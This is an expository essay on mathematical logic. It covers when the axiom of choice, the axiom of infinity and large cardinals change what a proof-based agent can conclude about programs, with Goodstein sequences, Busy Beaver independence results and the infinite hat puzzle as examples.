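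Logicians classify such statements by the pattern of those quantifiers. A Σ¹₂ statement has the form "there is a set X such that for every set Y, ...", where the rest has quantifiers only over natural numbers. An example is "There is a policy that keeps the reactor safe whatever the readings". A Π¹₂ statement begins instead with "for every set X there is a set Y such that ...". The superscript 1 means that these opening quantifiers range over sets of numbers, and the subscript is the number of alternating set quantifiers.

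In 1961 Joseph Shoenfield proved that all Σ¹₂ and Π¹₂ statements have the same truth value in L as in V. The five steps above therefore work for them too, so ZF proves every Σ¹₂ or Π¹₂ statement that ZFC proves.

This is harder to show than the arithmetical case because L may lack some sets of natural numbers, so V might contain a successful policy that is missing from L. Shoenfield's proof shows that L would then contain another successful policy. Roughly, the proof builds in L a tree of partial attempts, in which each node is a finite piece of a policy together with a finite piece of evidence that it works. An infinite path through the tree yields a complete policy that succeeds. If L had no infinite path, it would contain a labelling of the nodes with ordinals that decrease along every branch. Ordinals cannot decrease forever in V either, so V would have no infinite path and hence no successful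 policy.

At the next level the truth values can differ. In *Status of AC*, a thread on the same mailing list, Solovay (2006) gives the example "every real number is constructible" (that is, in L). This Π¹₃ statement is true in L but not provable in ZFC.

One can still remove the axiom of choice from proofs of statements a little higher in the hierarchy. Friedman (2006) states in *Status of AC* that ZF proves every Π¹₄ statement that ZFC proves, and gives a short argument in a follow-up. If ZF does not prove a Π¹₄ statement, then some model of ZF contains a counterexample to it, a set x of natural numbers. Repeating Gödel's construction in that model, but allowing the definitions to use x, produces a model where the axiom of choice is true and x is still a counterexample. ZFC therefore does not prove the statement either.

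| Type of statement | Quantifiers over sets of natural numbers | Can ZFC prove one that ZF cannot? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetical | None | No |
| Σ¹₂ | There is X, for every Y | No |
| Π¹₂ | For every X, there is Y | No |
| Π¹₄ | For every X, there is Y, for every Z, there is W | No |
| Σ¹₄ | There is X, for every Y, there is Z, for every W | Yes |

For the last row, Friedman gives an example from memory. Two sets of natural numbers have the same degree if each can be constructed from the other. ZFC proves that if for every n there are n sets with different degrees, then there is an infinite sequence of sets with different degrees. Without the axiom of choice this can fail, because a model may contain arbitrarily long finite lists of such sets but no way to select one list of each length.

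That example needs only a weak form of the axiom. Enayat (2015), in *On the arithmetical conservativity of ZFC + GCH over ZF*, notes that dependent choice can replace the full axiom for statements about natural numbers and sets of them, however many quantifiers the statements have. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. The axiom cannot always be removed from proofs about arbitrary sets, since it is needed, for example, to prove that every set can be well-ordered.

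### An agent that acts on proofs

The theorem is about what a set of axioms can prove, so it applies to actions only if an agent's actions depend on proofs. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) describes such an agent, based on work by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent and its environment are both programs that take no input. The environment's code includes the agent's program and outputs a number that the agent tries to maximize.

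One of the examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent outputs 1 to take only the opaque box, or 2 to take a second box containing 1,000 as well. The predictor runs a program that gives the same output as the agent, and puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box only if that output is 1. The agent searches for proofs about its environment and finds this pair of statements:

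- If the agent outputs 1, the environment outputs 1,000,000.
- If the agent outputs 2, the environment outputs 1,000.

It then outputs 1. Since the agent outputs only one number, one of the two "if" clauses is false, so the statement containing it is true whether or not its second half is true. The agent can still use both statements because it normally cannot prove which clause is false before it decides.

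A more general version would look for statements of the form "if I do this, the result is at least u" and take the action with the largest u it can guarantee. All such statements are arithmetical. "The program outputs 5" means that some natural number encodes a complete run of the program ending in 5, and a finite calculation can check any proposed run. ZF and ZFC therefore prove exactly the same guarantees, so any action an agent can justify in this way with the axiom of choice, it can also justify without it. For this type of agent, step 2 of Yudkowsky's argument is very nearly a theorem.

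Adding the axiom of choice could still affect an agent's search for proofs. An agent that stops after a fixed amount of searching might find a proof with one set of axioms and run out of time with the other. If it acts on the first suitable proof it finds, a change in the order of the search could also change its action. Statements about "the agent" also refer to the agent's own code, so if that code includes its list of axioms, adding the axiom of choice changes the program that the statements are about. The axiom still proves nothing new about either version, but the two versions could behave differently because of search limits or search order.

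### How much longer the proof becomes

If the search has a limit, the relative lengths of the ZF and ZFC proofs matter. Friedman estimated that removing the axiom of choice multiplies the length by "at most a very small linear factor" and adds a significant constant. He had not worked this out in detail, and he assumed a realistic version of set theory that allows abbreviations.

The translation into L explains both the constant and the factor in the estimate. The constant is the length needed to define L and prove its basic properties, which one has to do only once. The factor comes mostly from adding "in L" to the quantifiers in each line. The proof also gets longer because ZF has infinitely many axioms. One of its principles, for example, provides a separate axiom for each formula that might define a subset, and the new proof has to show that each such axiom used in the original proof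 holds in L.

Conservativity alone would not guarantee such a small increase. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak 1998) compares ZFC with Gödel–Bernays class theory, which adds classes too large to be sets but proves no new statements about sets. For any whole number *n*, consider the statement that no proof of a contradiction in ZFC is shorter than a tower of *n* 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). The length of the shortest proof of this statement in the class theory grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, but in ZFC it is at least some fixed power of the tower itself. A tower of only five 2s has almost 20,000 digits.

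Kowalik (2025) observes in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* that removing a conservative addition usually either lengthens proofs at most polynomially, by no more than a fixed power of the original length, or lengthens them beyond every bound made from a fixed number of exponentials. Removing the axiom of choice lengthens proofs of arithmetical statements at most polynomially.

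Translating a proof of an arithmetical statement into L lengthens it at most polynomially. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019), in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility*, prove that this bound holds for a translation between theories if the translated axioms have proofs of polynomial length and the step from a translated conclusion back to the original does too. The translation into L meets both conditions for arithmetical conclusions, because a fixed recipe produces the necessary proofs and their length grows moderately with the formulas involved.

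The conditions are needed even when the translation is trivial. Enayat and colleagues give the example of adding to Peano arithmetic, as axioms, a list of statements it already proves, each asserting that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to some enormous length. Since these are already theorems, the translation can leave every statement unchanged. But their proofs in Peano arithmetic are so long that having them as axioms shortens some proofs by more than an exponential amount.

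The axiom of choice makes some proofs enormously shorter, but not proofs of arithmetical statements. Pudlak presents a theorem of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski which implies that, for any computable function f, some theorem of ZF has a ZFC proof of some length n but no ZF proof of length f(n) or less. These theorems have the form "either the axiom of choice is true or ψ is". ZFC proves any such statement almost immediately, because the first half is an axiom. A proof in ZF must derive ψ from the axiom's negation, which can take an extremely long proof. The agent above has no use for these statements, because they contain the axiom of choice and so are not guarantees about programs.

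An agent that accepts only ZF can also avoid most of the extra work by reasoning as if the axiom of choice were available and converting a proof only when it needs the ZF version. *Eliminating AC* (McLarty, 2013) makes a similar point about human mathematicians, arguing that choice is "not a genuine assumption" in a proof of an arithmetical statement, because ZF proves that one may use it there.

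### Adopting the opposite axiom

So far we have compared an agent that accepts the axiom of choice with one that has no view about it. The flip test might instead replace the axiom with its negation, and an agent that believes the axiom is false could in principle prove statements that cannot be proved in ZF or ZFC.

Adding the negation of the axiom of choice to ZF does not let it prove any new arithmetical statements either. The argument uses forcing, which Cohen invented to show that the axiom is independent of ZF. *Paul Cohen 1* (2007) describes forcing as a way to create new models of ZF with particular properties. We start with any model of ZF and take the L inside it. We then use forcing to add new sets to L and keep only some of them, chosen so that certain collections have no choice function. This gives a model of ZF in which the axiom of choice is false. Forcing adds no new ordinals,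 so all these models have the same natural numbers. If ZF together with the negation of choice proves an arithmetical statement, the statement is true in the new model, and therefore in L and in the starting model. Since we could have started with any model of ZF, ZF alone proves the statement.

ZF thus proves the same arithmetical statements with the axiom of choice, with its negation, or with neither. For these statements, it makes no difference whether flipping Yudkowsky's bit removes the axiom or replaces it with its negation.

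Some axioms that contradict choice do have new arithmetical consequences. The best known is the axiom of determinacy, which Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed in 1962. It concerns games in which two players take turns naming natural numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance, and otherwise the second player wins. The axiom states that in every such game, one of the players has a strategy that always wins.

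The axiom of choice implies that some of these games have no winning strategy for either player. It lets us put all possible strategies in a well-ordered list. For each strategy in turn, we pick an unused sequence in which the player follows that strategy, and declare it a loss for that player. There are always enough unused sequences to continue, so every strategy loses at least once.

Determinacy is much stronger than the denial of choice alone. ZF with determinacy proves that the part of L built before the first uncountable stage is a model of ZFC. A theory with a model is consistent, so ZF with determinacy also proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will never halt. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove this if it is consistent. An agent that accepted determinacy could therefore refuse a bet that this program will halt, based on a proof that an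 agent using ZFC does not have.

The negation of choice adds no arithmetical theorems, so the new arithmetical theorems must come from what determinacy asserts beyond that negation. They therefore don't show that the axiom of choice affects actions. Some large cardinal axioms are compatible with choice and prove the same fact about the program. A fair flip test should replace the axiom of choice with its negation alone, so that the test doesn't measure the added strength of the replacement.

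### A theorem about language models

Researchers occasionally remove the axiom of choice from a proof because they are studying computers. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) study the claim that every language model must give false answers to infinitely many questions. They treat a language model as a computable function from finite strings to finite strings, assign each input a set of acceptable outputs, and call any output outside that set a hallucination. They prove that for some assignment of acceptable outputs, every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

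The proof numbers all the language models and all the strings. It defines the only acceptable output for the *i*-th string as one that none of the first *i* models produces for that string. The 50th model is therefore wrong about the 50th string and every string after it, and every other model is likewise wrong from the string with its own number onward.

An earlier proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) selected an arbitrary suitable output at each of infinitely many steps, which Suzuki and colleagues describe as a use of the axiom of choice. Suzuki and colleagues avoid the axiom by always taking the suitable string with the lowest number. They explain in an appendix that they are interested in the physical behaviour of computers, so the result should not depend on which of the usual axiom systems one adopts.

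The change illustrates how easy it often is to remove the axiom by hand. Strings have a natural numbering, so a rule like the one for Russell's boots was available from the start. Shoenfield's theorem would also have guaranteed a proof in ZF, because the whole claim is simpler than a Σ¹₂ statement. An assignment of acceptable outputs can be encoded as a set of natural numbers, and the rest of the claim is about programs and strings. But that proof would go through L, and the explicit rule takes only one line.

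Suzuki and colleagues did not check whether the rest of the paper uses the axiom. That part shows that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. It relies on ordinary probability theory, in which mathematicians often assume choice without mentioning it. Suzuki and colleagues think the axiom would be difficult to remove there and see no practical benefit in removing it. Shoenfield's theorem probably covers this result too, because the result uses probability distributions over finite strings, and a single set of natural numbers can encode each distribution.

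## Axioms that do change what an agent can conclude about programs

The axiom of choice adds no theorems about what programs do, but other axioms of set theory add many. ZF proves things about programs that Peano arithmetic cannot, such as the theorem that every Goodstein sequence stops, which was the example in Yudkowsky's 2004 message. Axioms stronger than ZF prove still more.

### Goodstein sequences

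Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, define the sequence for a starting number as follows:

1. Write the number as a sum of powers of 2. Write the exponents in the same way, then the exponents of the exponents, until no number larger than 2 is left. For example, 266 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2.
2. Replace every 2 with a 3, and subtract 1.
3. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1. Continue like this, raising the base by one each time, and stop at zero.

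In base 2, 3 is 2 + 1, so the first step replaces the 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, giving 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3, 3 is the base itself, so the next step replaces it with 4 and subtracts 1, giving 3 again. In base 4, 3 contains no 4s to replace, so from here on only the subtraction has an effect. The sequence 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 reaches zero after five steps.

The sequence from 4 begins like this:

| Step | Base | Value | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
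|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 1 | 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 4 | 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

Kirby and Paris report that the Goodstein sequence starting at 4 first reaches zero at step 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3, a number with about 121 million digits. Sladek (2007), in *The Termite and the Tower*, gives a figure larger by one because he counts terms, including the initial 4, rather than steps.

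One can work out this number by hand. At step 3 the base is 5 and no units are left over. The next step raises the base to 6 and breaks up one of the 6s, leaving 5 units, which run out five steps later, at base 11. Using up one multiple of the base takes the base from *b* to 2*b* + 1, so *b* + 1 doubles. After *b* + 1 has gone from 6 to 12 to 24, only the two squares remain. Using up the first square takes 24 more doublings, which bring *b* + 1 to 24 × 2^24 = 402,653,184. The second square takes 402,653,184 doublings, which bring *b* + 1 to 3 × 2^402,653,211. The final base is one less than this, and the base started at 2 and rose by one at each step, so the number of steps is 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3.

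### Why every sequence reaches zero

The proof uses the ordinals, which labelled the stages of the universe of sets in the previous section. The ordinals continue well past ω and ω + 1 to ω·2, ω², ω^ω and taller towers of ωs. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀ (epsilon-zero). Replacing the base with ω in each term of a Goodstein sequence gives an ordinal below ε₀, as in the last column of the table.

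Raising the base doesn't change this ordinal, because ω replaces the base whether it is 5 or 6. Subtracting 1 lowers the ordinal, so the ordinals decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow. Every nonempty set of ordinals has a smallest member, so ordinals cannot decrease forever, and the sequence must reach zero.

Reuben Goodstein proved this in 1944, in a more general form that lets the base rise by any amount at each step. According to Rathjen's *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (2014), the draft that Goodstein submitted in 1942 also asserted that number theory could not prove the theorem. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the general theorem concerns arbitrary infinite sequences of bases, so the language of number theory cannot express it. Goodstein deleted the passage. Rathjen shows that Goodstein could have made the assertion correct by restricting the theorem to sequences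 that a simple kind of program can generate.

### What Peano arithmetic can prove

Kirby and Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, even for the simple version in which the base rises by one, which is an arithmetical statement. The obstacle is the length of the sequences, and Sladek explains it with a hierarchy of functions. The first adds 1 to *n*. Each later function applies the one before it *n* times to *n*, which gives 2*n*, then *n* × 2^*n*, then something larger than a tower of *n* 2s. The hierarchy continues through the ordinals, with a function for each. In 1952 Kreisel showed that if PA can prove that a program always produces an answer, then some function below ε₀ in the hierarchy eventually outgrows the program's answers. The lengths of Goodstein sequences grow about as fast as the function at ε₀, so PA cannot prove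 that a program computing these lengths always finishes.

PA can still prove that any particular sequence reaches zero, and Sladek gives two methods. One is to calculate every term, which for the sequence from 4 would take a proof with more lines than anyone could write. The other is to restrict the ordinal argument to the ordinals the sequence needs. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can prove induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀, though not up to ε₀ itself. For the sequence from 4, induction up to ω^ω is more than enough.

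### The compression argument

Yudkowsky used this difference between PA and ZFC to argue for adopting ZFC. Being able to prove the general theorem saves an agent work, but he also thought the theorem made ZFC a more "compressed explanation" of how numbers, and hence physical processes, behave. He compared an agent using PA to someone who has a record of every experiment in which momentum was conserved but cannot state the general law. By Occam's razor, he argued, the agent should prefer the theory that yields the law. W. V. Quine had made a related argument that the needs of science can justify belief in mathematical objects.

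However, PA needs fewer separate proofs than this comparison suggests. Kirby and Paris also proved a graded version of their result, in which more complicated forms of induction cover taller towers of exponents. This implies that a single proof in PA covers every starting number below a tower of ten 2s. Even a tower of six 2s has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write it out. An agent using PA could therefore store that one theorem and use it for every starting number it will ever see written out in full. The general theorem is still better, because it also covers numbers that the agent can only describe, but it would save the agent very little effort if Goodstein sequences were its only use.

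### Which axioms do the work

Yudkowsky wrote that he wished he knew exactly which axioms of ZFC were responsible for Goodstein's theorem, and he correctly doubted that choice was one of them. The axiom of infinity, which asserts that there is an infinite set, makes the difference. Sladek describes the theory obtained from ZFC by replacing this axiom with an axiom that all sets are finite. That theory proves exactly the same things about numbers as PA, so it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, even though it has the axiom of choice, which follows from its other axioms because all sets are finite. ZF, which has infinity but not choice, does prove Goodstein's theorem.

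The theorem uses only a small part of what the axiom of infinity provides. The behavior of Goodstein sequences can be explained without infinite sets, which Yudkowsky said he would be forced to believe in if they were the simplest explanation. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a name made of finitely many symbols, such as "ω²·2 + ω + 5", and Rathjen explains that one compares two such names much as one compares two numbers written in the same base. One can therefore add to PA the principle that no simple program can print an endless list of these names in decreasing order. This is a form of induction up to ε₀, stated in terms of programs and strings. PA with this principle proves that all the Goodstein sequences of Kirby and Paris reach zero.

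*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) includes a claim that is equivalent to this principle over PA and may be more natural for an agent, namely that whenever PA proves that a program halts, the program does halt. An agent that uses PA to predict what programs will do already relies on this claim each time it acts on such a proof. If it also adds the claim to PA as an axiom, it can prove Goodstein's theorem, because PA proves that for each starting number there is a PA proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero.

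Whether this is the simplest explanation depends on how one measures simplicity. The extra principle is short and mentions no infinite sets. But the axiom of infinity implies it along with many other results, and few people would think of induction up to ε₀ without first learning about infinite ordinals.

### How much shorter proofs become

A stronger theory saves much more work on questions about proofs. Suppose a program reads a document of up to *n* symbols and sounds an alarm if the document is a valid PA proof of 0 = 1. An agent wants to prove in advance that no document of that length will set off the alarm.

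In ZF this takes one short general argument. The natural numbers form a set, all the axioms of PA are true of that set, and the rules of logic never lead from true statements to false ones. So no document, however long, is a PA proof of 0 = 1. To apply this theorem to a document of a trillion symbols, the agent only has to substitute a 13-digit number.

PA can prove each of these statements too, but its shortest proof is at least some fixed power of *n* symbols long. Pudlak's survey of proof lengths gives the same kind of lower bound for proofs in ZFC about ZFC, and the bound also applies to PA. The theorem does not specify the power, so it does not determine how much shorter ZF's proofs would be at a trillion symbols. But the gap grows without limit as the documents get longer, and a computer can read a document of a trillion symbols.

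A theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski gives an even larger gap. Suppose we add to PA any statement it cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem. Then for any computable function f, some statement that PA already proves has a proof of some length n in the new system, but no proof in PA of length f(n) or less. With the axiom of choice, the statements whose proofs shortened this much mention choice and are of no use for predicting programs. Here they can be arithmetical, although the examples from the theorem's proof are still artificial.

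### Programs that search for a contradiction

Now suppose the program generates every PA proof, one after another, and halts if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that this program runs forever. ZF can prove it, by the argument above.

ZF is again stronger than necessary. In 1936 Gentzen assigned each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to convert any proof of a contradiction into one with a smaller ordinal. If such a proof existed, repeating the conversion would produce an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. Induction up to ε₀ rules out such a sequence, so it is enough to prove that PA is consistent. It is also enough to prove Goodstein's theorem.

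This difference can affect an action. Suppose an agent can sell a ticket for 3, but must pay the holder 10 if the program ever halts. Like the agent in *Controlling Constant Programs*, it considers only outcomes that it can prove. With ZF it can prove that selling earns 3, so it sells. With PA it can prove only that selling earns at least −7, while declining earns 0, so it declines. Switching between ZF and ZFC would not change its choice. An agent that also acts on probabilities might sell the ticket without a proof, since people are very confident that PA is consistent, so how much the axioms affect an agent's actions depends on its design.

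If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF runs forever. One can add either "it halts" or "it never halts" as an axiom without creating a contradiction. As with the axiom of choice, the flip test can switch the belief without making the agent inconsistent, but here the switch changes what the agent does. An agent that accepts "it halts" would pay almost 10 for a ticket that pays 10 when the program halts, and it would never get its money back.

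The agent would also never see evidence that it was wrong, because it could always expect the program to halt later. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018) writes that even someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter about the axiom of choice should require axioms to have only true consequences for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms imply that a machine halts, it should halt when someone runs it, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

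### The smallest known machine that ZF cannot settle

These programs can be small. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Logicians often measure its size by its number of states, allowing only the symbols 0 and 1 on the tape. The *n*th Busy Beaver number, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that an *n*-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape.

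*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. It also notes that any claim that all numbers have some checkable property is equivalent to a claim that a particular Turing machine never halts. One such claim is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with 25 states tests the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds an exception. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes a machine with only 15 states whose halting depends on a conjecture in number theory by Paul Erdős.

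BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records the smallest machines whose behaviour ZF cannot settle, assuming that ZF is consistent and proves nothing false about programs. The size fell by half in October 2026:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
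| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The current record holder looks for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. It has 215 states, so its table of rules has 430 entries. The last three machines come with computer-checked proofs, which their contributors wrote with the help of AI models. All the results also hold for ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice to ZF yields no new theorems about programs.

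ZF can settle whether any machine with five or fewer states halts on a blank tape, since the proof of BB(5) uses only methods available in ZF. The smallest machine whose halting ZF cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson originally conjectured that the minimum was at most 20 for ZF and at most 10 for PA. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), he considered lowering the conjecture for ZFC to 7, 8 or 9.

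BusyBeaverWiki also describes how an agent that knew the value of BB(215) could in principle determine whether ZF is consistent. The agent would run the 215-state machine for BB(215) steps. If the machine had not halted by then, it never would, and ZF would be consistent. ZF cannot prove the value of BB(215).

### Large cardinals

Axioms that assert the existence of very large infinite sets have consequences for these machines. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal, one of the smaller kinds of large cardinal, implies that some set is a model of ZFC. It therefore implies, as the axiom of determinacy does, that a search for contradictions in ZFC never halts. An agent that accepts such a cardinal could sell a ticket on that search at a guaranteed profit, but an agent limited to ZFC could not.

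The 7,910-state machine of 2016 depended on a much stronger axiom. Yedidia and Aaronson based it on a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. Aaronson acknowledged in *Three announcements* that proving the machine runs forever required assuming a large cardinal axiom called SRP. Friedman has not published a proof that the statement has the required independence. O'Rear's machine avoided the problem by searching directly for a contradiction in set theory, so it runs forever if set theory is consistent.

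There are also such machines for theories stronger than ZFC. In February 2026 Matthew House built one with 493 states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus an axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, which is considerably stronger than assuming an inaccessible cardinal exists. If that theory is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Adding a still stronger axiom makes this provable, but the resulting theory, if consistent, cannot settle whether some other machine halts.

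Yudkowsky remarked in 2009 that he had never observed a large cardinal. These results show how believing in one could still change an agent's bet. But the agent would make the same profit on the ticket if it instead assumed only that ZFC is consistent, which is a statement about a program. As with Goodstein's theorem, the infinite object gives the agent a reason to expect the program to behave in a certain way, and a single axiom about such objects can replace many separate assumptions about programs.

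It is less clear how often an agent would encounter such a question outside logic. Aaronson wrote in 2018 that nobody knew whether any major open problem in ordinary mathematics was independent of the standard axioms, ZFC. One of his examples was whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He said a proof that ZFC cannot settle this question would be unambiguous evidence that incompleteness matters in normal mathematical practice.

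### Is "it never halts" a prediction?

One can object that selling a ticket on an endless search is not a real test, since no one will ever observe that a program runs forever. Yudkowsky's 2013 dialogue *Second-Order Logic* takes up this question. First-order PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express. Second-order logic replaces them with a single axiom about all properties. On the usual interpretation, this axiom rules out the nonstandard numbers that first-order theories always allow.

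The first speaker imagines a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA. Second-order arithmetic implies that the machine runs forever, but PA does not, because in some models of PA the machine halts after a nonstandard number of steps. The speaker treats the conclusion that it runs forever as a belief about experience, because it means he should expect never to see the machine halt. He adds "note falsifiability", since seeing it halt once would prove him wrong.

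This answers the objection well. "It never halts" implies that the machine will still be running after a million steps, after a billion, and so on, and an observer can check each of these predictions. Many scientific laws are in the same position, since no finite number of experiments can confirm that momentum is always conserved. Goodstein's theorem is less testable. No observation can refute the claim that a sequence eventually reaches zero, and for the sequence starting from 4, none could confirm it either. A computer that performed 10^50 steps a second for 10^50 years would complete fewer than 10^108 steps, which is too few to reach zero.

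The second speaker replies that the prediction doesn't need second-order logic, because ZF also proves that PA is consistent. The first speaker asks about the machine that looks for contradictions in ZF. He argues that if we need a stronger theory to rule out its halting, and then a stronger one again, we seem to be assuming all along that real time contains only standard moments, and choosing theories to match. He also argues again from simplicity that it would be a strange coincidence if infinitely many separate induction axioms all held for physical time, unless a single principle lay behind them.

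The dialogue ends without settling how second-order logic would help an AI. The second speaker explains that a second-order theory can be reinterpreted as a first-order theory with two sorts of objects, numbers and collections of numbers, and that the same proofs still work. An agent that works by proofs would therefore behave the same way under either interpretation. By the standard of 2004, the choice between them seems to matter as little as the axiom of choice. The additional axioms about which collections exist are the useful part, because they allow the agent to prove that the machine runs forever.

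### If only bounded runs matter

Ultrafinitists doubt that it makes sense to talk about numbers too large to reach by counting or computing. An ultrafinitist could accept all the points above about proofs and still deny that any of them matter to an agent. A physical machine runs for a limited number of steps, so the agent only needs to know whether the program halts within that limit. The second speaker in the dialogue makes a milder version of this point, suggesting that the universe may run out of usable energy before any very long computation finishes.

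The first speaker answers that nobody knows this for certain, and that he would not want to build an AI that assumed its lifespan was finite. This is reasonable, and it fits the 2004 argument, which allows for effects on probabilities. If an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that computation can continue forever, then whether a program ever halts affects the expected utility of a ticket with no expiry date, though perhaps only slightly.

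Even so, the ultrafinitist is right about many of the examples. A search that tries binary strings in order of length must check more than 10^30 of them to cover every string of up to 100 symbols. PA can itself rule out contradictions that short, and the proofs grow only moderately with the number of symbols. An agent that sold tickets on such a search, with a realistic expiry date, would benefit little from ZF.

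The alarm program is a harder case for the ultrafinitist because someone else supplies the document it checks, which can therefore be longer than any that an exhaustive search could reach. "No document of up to a trillion symbols will set off the alarm" is a bounded claim about a run that an ordinary computer could complete. It is provable in both PA and ZF, but the proof in ZF is short, while any proof in PA may be far too long to find. An agent with limited time could therefore act differently depending on whether it accepted ZF or only PA, even if it cared only about that one run.

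## Infinite tasks in which set theory decides whether a strategy exists

The reactor policy discussed earlier responds only to finite histories of sensor readings, which is why Shoenfield's theorem applies to it. Other tasks require a response to an entire infinite sequence of observations. A strategy for one of these tasks is a function on infinite sequences. In general, a set of natural numbers cannot encode such a function, so the theorem does not apply. For some of these tasks, a winning strategy exists if the axiom of choice is true and may not exist if it is false.

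These tasks are the most serious apparent counterexamples to Yudkowsky's claim, because an agent's payoff could depend on having such a strategy. Whether they are real counterexamples depends on what an agent would require to use such a strategy.

### The infinite hat puzzle

Hardin and Taylor, in *An Introduction to Infinite Hat Problems*, credit the puzzle to Yuval Gabay and Michael O'Connor, who devised it in 2004 as graduate students at Cornell. There is one player for each natural number, and each gets a red or blue hat. Everyone can see all the hats except their own. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate afterwards, and they all guess their own colours at the same time. If only finitely many are wrong, every player receives $1 million.

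With finitely many players, no strategy can guarantee that more than half of them guess right. If fair coin flips decide the colours, the other hats tell a player nothing about their own, so each player has an even chance of being right. Eldredge (2025) explains in *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game* that a strategy can only affect how the correct guesses are grouped. For example, two players can ensure that exactly one of them is right if one guesses the colour they see and the other guesses the opposite of the colour they see.

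With infinitely many players, the axiom of choice provides a strategy that always wins:

1. The players treat two assignments of hats as equivalent if they differ for only finitely many players. This sorts all possible assignments into classes.
2. Before the game, they choose one assignment from each class as its representative, and everyone memorises the same choices.
3. Once the hats are on, each player works out which class the actual assignment belongs to. A player's own hat is the only one they cannot see, and a single hat never changes the class.
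4. Each player guesses the colour that the representative gives them.

Together, the guesses match the representative. The actual assignment is in the same class, so it differs from the representative for only finitely many players, and only those players guess wrong. For example, if everyone has a red hat and the representative is red except for players 3 and 8, those two players guess blue and everyone else guesses correctly.

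The number of wrong guesses is always finite, but no strategy can keep it below a fixed limit. If at most 10 players could be wrong, 21 players could treat everyone else's hats as fixed and always get a majority of their own guesses right, which is impossible for a finite group.

Step 2 requires the axiom of choice. Each class is countable, but there are uncountably many classes and no obvious rule for picking a member from each. "Take the assignment with the fewest red hats" fails for any class whose assignments have infinitely many hats of each colour. The classes are much like Russell's pairs of socks, except that each has infinitely many members.

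### What happens without the axiom

Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. These include the sets people use in practice, but the axiom of choice implies that some sets are not measurable. Eldredge proves that if coin flips decide the hat colours and each player's guess is a measurable function of the hats they see, then with probability 1 infinitely many players guess wrong. Such a team therefore wins the prize with probability 0, even though a full set of representatives would guarantee a win.

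A short argument shows the conflict with probability. Suppose some strategy always wins, and let D be the set of assignments for which every player from number 100 onwards guesses right. If D had a positive probability, some pattern for the first *n* hats would make D more than 50% likely. Changing the hat of one player beyond both *n* and 100 would make that player wrong, because they cannot see the change and so make the same guess. The changed assignments therefore lie outside D, but given the same pattern they are just as likely as those in D. Two sets that do not overlap cannot each be more than 50% likely, so D cannot have a positive probability.

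So D has probability 0 if it has a probability at all, and the same is true with any other number in place of 100. But if the strategy wins, every assignment belongs to one of these sets. Countably many sets of probability 0 cannot add up to 1, so at least one of the sets must be nonmeasurable.

So if every set of real numbers were measurable, no winning strategy would exist. Robert Solovay showed that the measurability of every set of real numbers is consistent with ZF and dependent choice, assuming that the existence of an inaccessible cardinal is consistent with ZFC. Hardin and Taylor avoid that assumption by using the property of Baire, a different sense in which a set can be well-behaved. If ZF is consistent, it has models with dependent choice in which every set of real numbers has this property. In these models, every strategy for the hat puzzle fails for some assignment of hats.

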